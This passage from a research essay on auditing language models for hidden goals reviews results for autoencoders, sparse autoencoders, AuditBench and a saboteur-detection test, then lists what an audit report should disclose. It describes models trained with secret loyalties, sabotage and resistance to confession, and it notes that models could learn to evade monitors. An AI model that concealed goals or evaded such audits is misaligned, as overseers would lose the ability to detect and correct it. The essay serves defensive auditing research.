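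Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without the training data. SAEs trained on general text did not reliably help in any setup. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the planted model and failed with one trained without the invented documents. An SAE may therefore serve partly as a way to search its own training data, and an auditor using one trained on general text could find a feature that strongly matches a single bias but none that matches the underlying cause.

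The autoencoder's advantage comes with qualifications. The researchers built it from a copy of the planted model, which already contained the relevant knowledge. The output of a version trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers also extended the rules for grading the agents' reports to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued.

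Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. Every set let it chat with the version, and an investigation counted as a success if one of Haiku's ten final guesses was right.

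| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering with an "honesty" direction | 22.3% |

In each of the three most successful setups, a second language model wrote a varied set of inputs and the agent read the results, without using tools that examine the audited model's internals. Such internal tools did help with some models. When researchers had trained the behaviour into models using documents that described it, and had used the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, the average success rate was 46.9 per cent with internal tools and 40.2 per cent without them. The tools made little difference for models that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations,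 and SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model.

The poor result for honesty steering is striking because the direction came from pairs of honest and dishonest replies, much like the auditor's. With 896 audits per tool, a drop of 13 percentage points is too large to blame on variation between runs. The drop doesn't show that the direction was misnamed, because the agent saw a steered reply beside every normal one, and the extra text may have misled it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool's output can contain the right evidence without helping the agent, which may use the tool too little, fail to separate signal from noise, or fail to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more capable investigator might therefore get more out of the same internal tools. But the steering result does show that an auditor can't assume that a direction called "honesty" will make a model answer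 honestly.

Auditors' success with planted models also depends on how well the models conceal their goals. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's own procedure in which a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and accused neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and with only three of them, the true detection rate could be as low as 37 per cent. AuditBench's results also varied with the method of planting, and a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training might leave different traces from a planted one.

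No study described here measures what the names contribute. An organiser could test this by giving every team the same planted models and directions, but giving half the teams the correct names and the other half the same names shuffled. If both groups did equally well, the teams would have succeeded through questioning or the activating texts, not because of the names.

### What an audit report should disclose

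A reader who learns only that a probe "matched honesty" can't tell whether the match came from a single comparison or was the best of a million. Published work already supplies some of this missing information. *Finding "misaligned persona" features* gives the size of the dictionary, the cosines of the chosen features and a comparison with harmless training. The Mythos Preview system card identifies which findings come from earlier versions of the model and shows sample texts for many of its features. For the auditor's chatbot, a full account would include at least the following.

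| Item | What the auditor would report |
|---|---|
| Names tried | Every library and dictionary she searched, every layer and type of probe she tried, and the ten best matches, not just "honesty" |
| Null | The best match in each of 1,000 repeats with shuffled labels, and the matches of probes for unrelated distinctions, such as Python against Java |
| Source texts | How she collected and labelled her 400 replies, examples from both sides of the library's contrast, and which model wrote them |
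| Rival concepts | The rivals she listed in advance, such as apology, deference and agreement, with the match for each and the results on replies that separate them from honesty |
| Causal tests | The effects of steering in both directions and of ablation on whole replies, beside those of random directions, including any tests that found no effect |

She should also name the exact version of the chatbot, since a direction found in an early version may behave differently in the released one. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed over the later stages of training. If she uses the probe as an alarm, she should report its detection and false-alarm rates, the number of conversations used to calculate each, and how common she expects concealment to be.

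Some of this evidence may be impossible to publish. Conversations can contain private information, and a company may not want to reveal a monitor that a future model could learn to evade. In that case, the auditor could give an outside reviewer the direction, the labelled replies and access to the model. The reviewer could then repeat the search with names the auditor left out.
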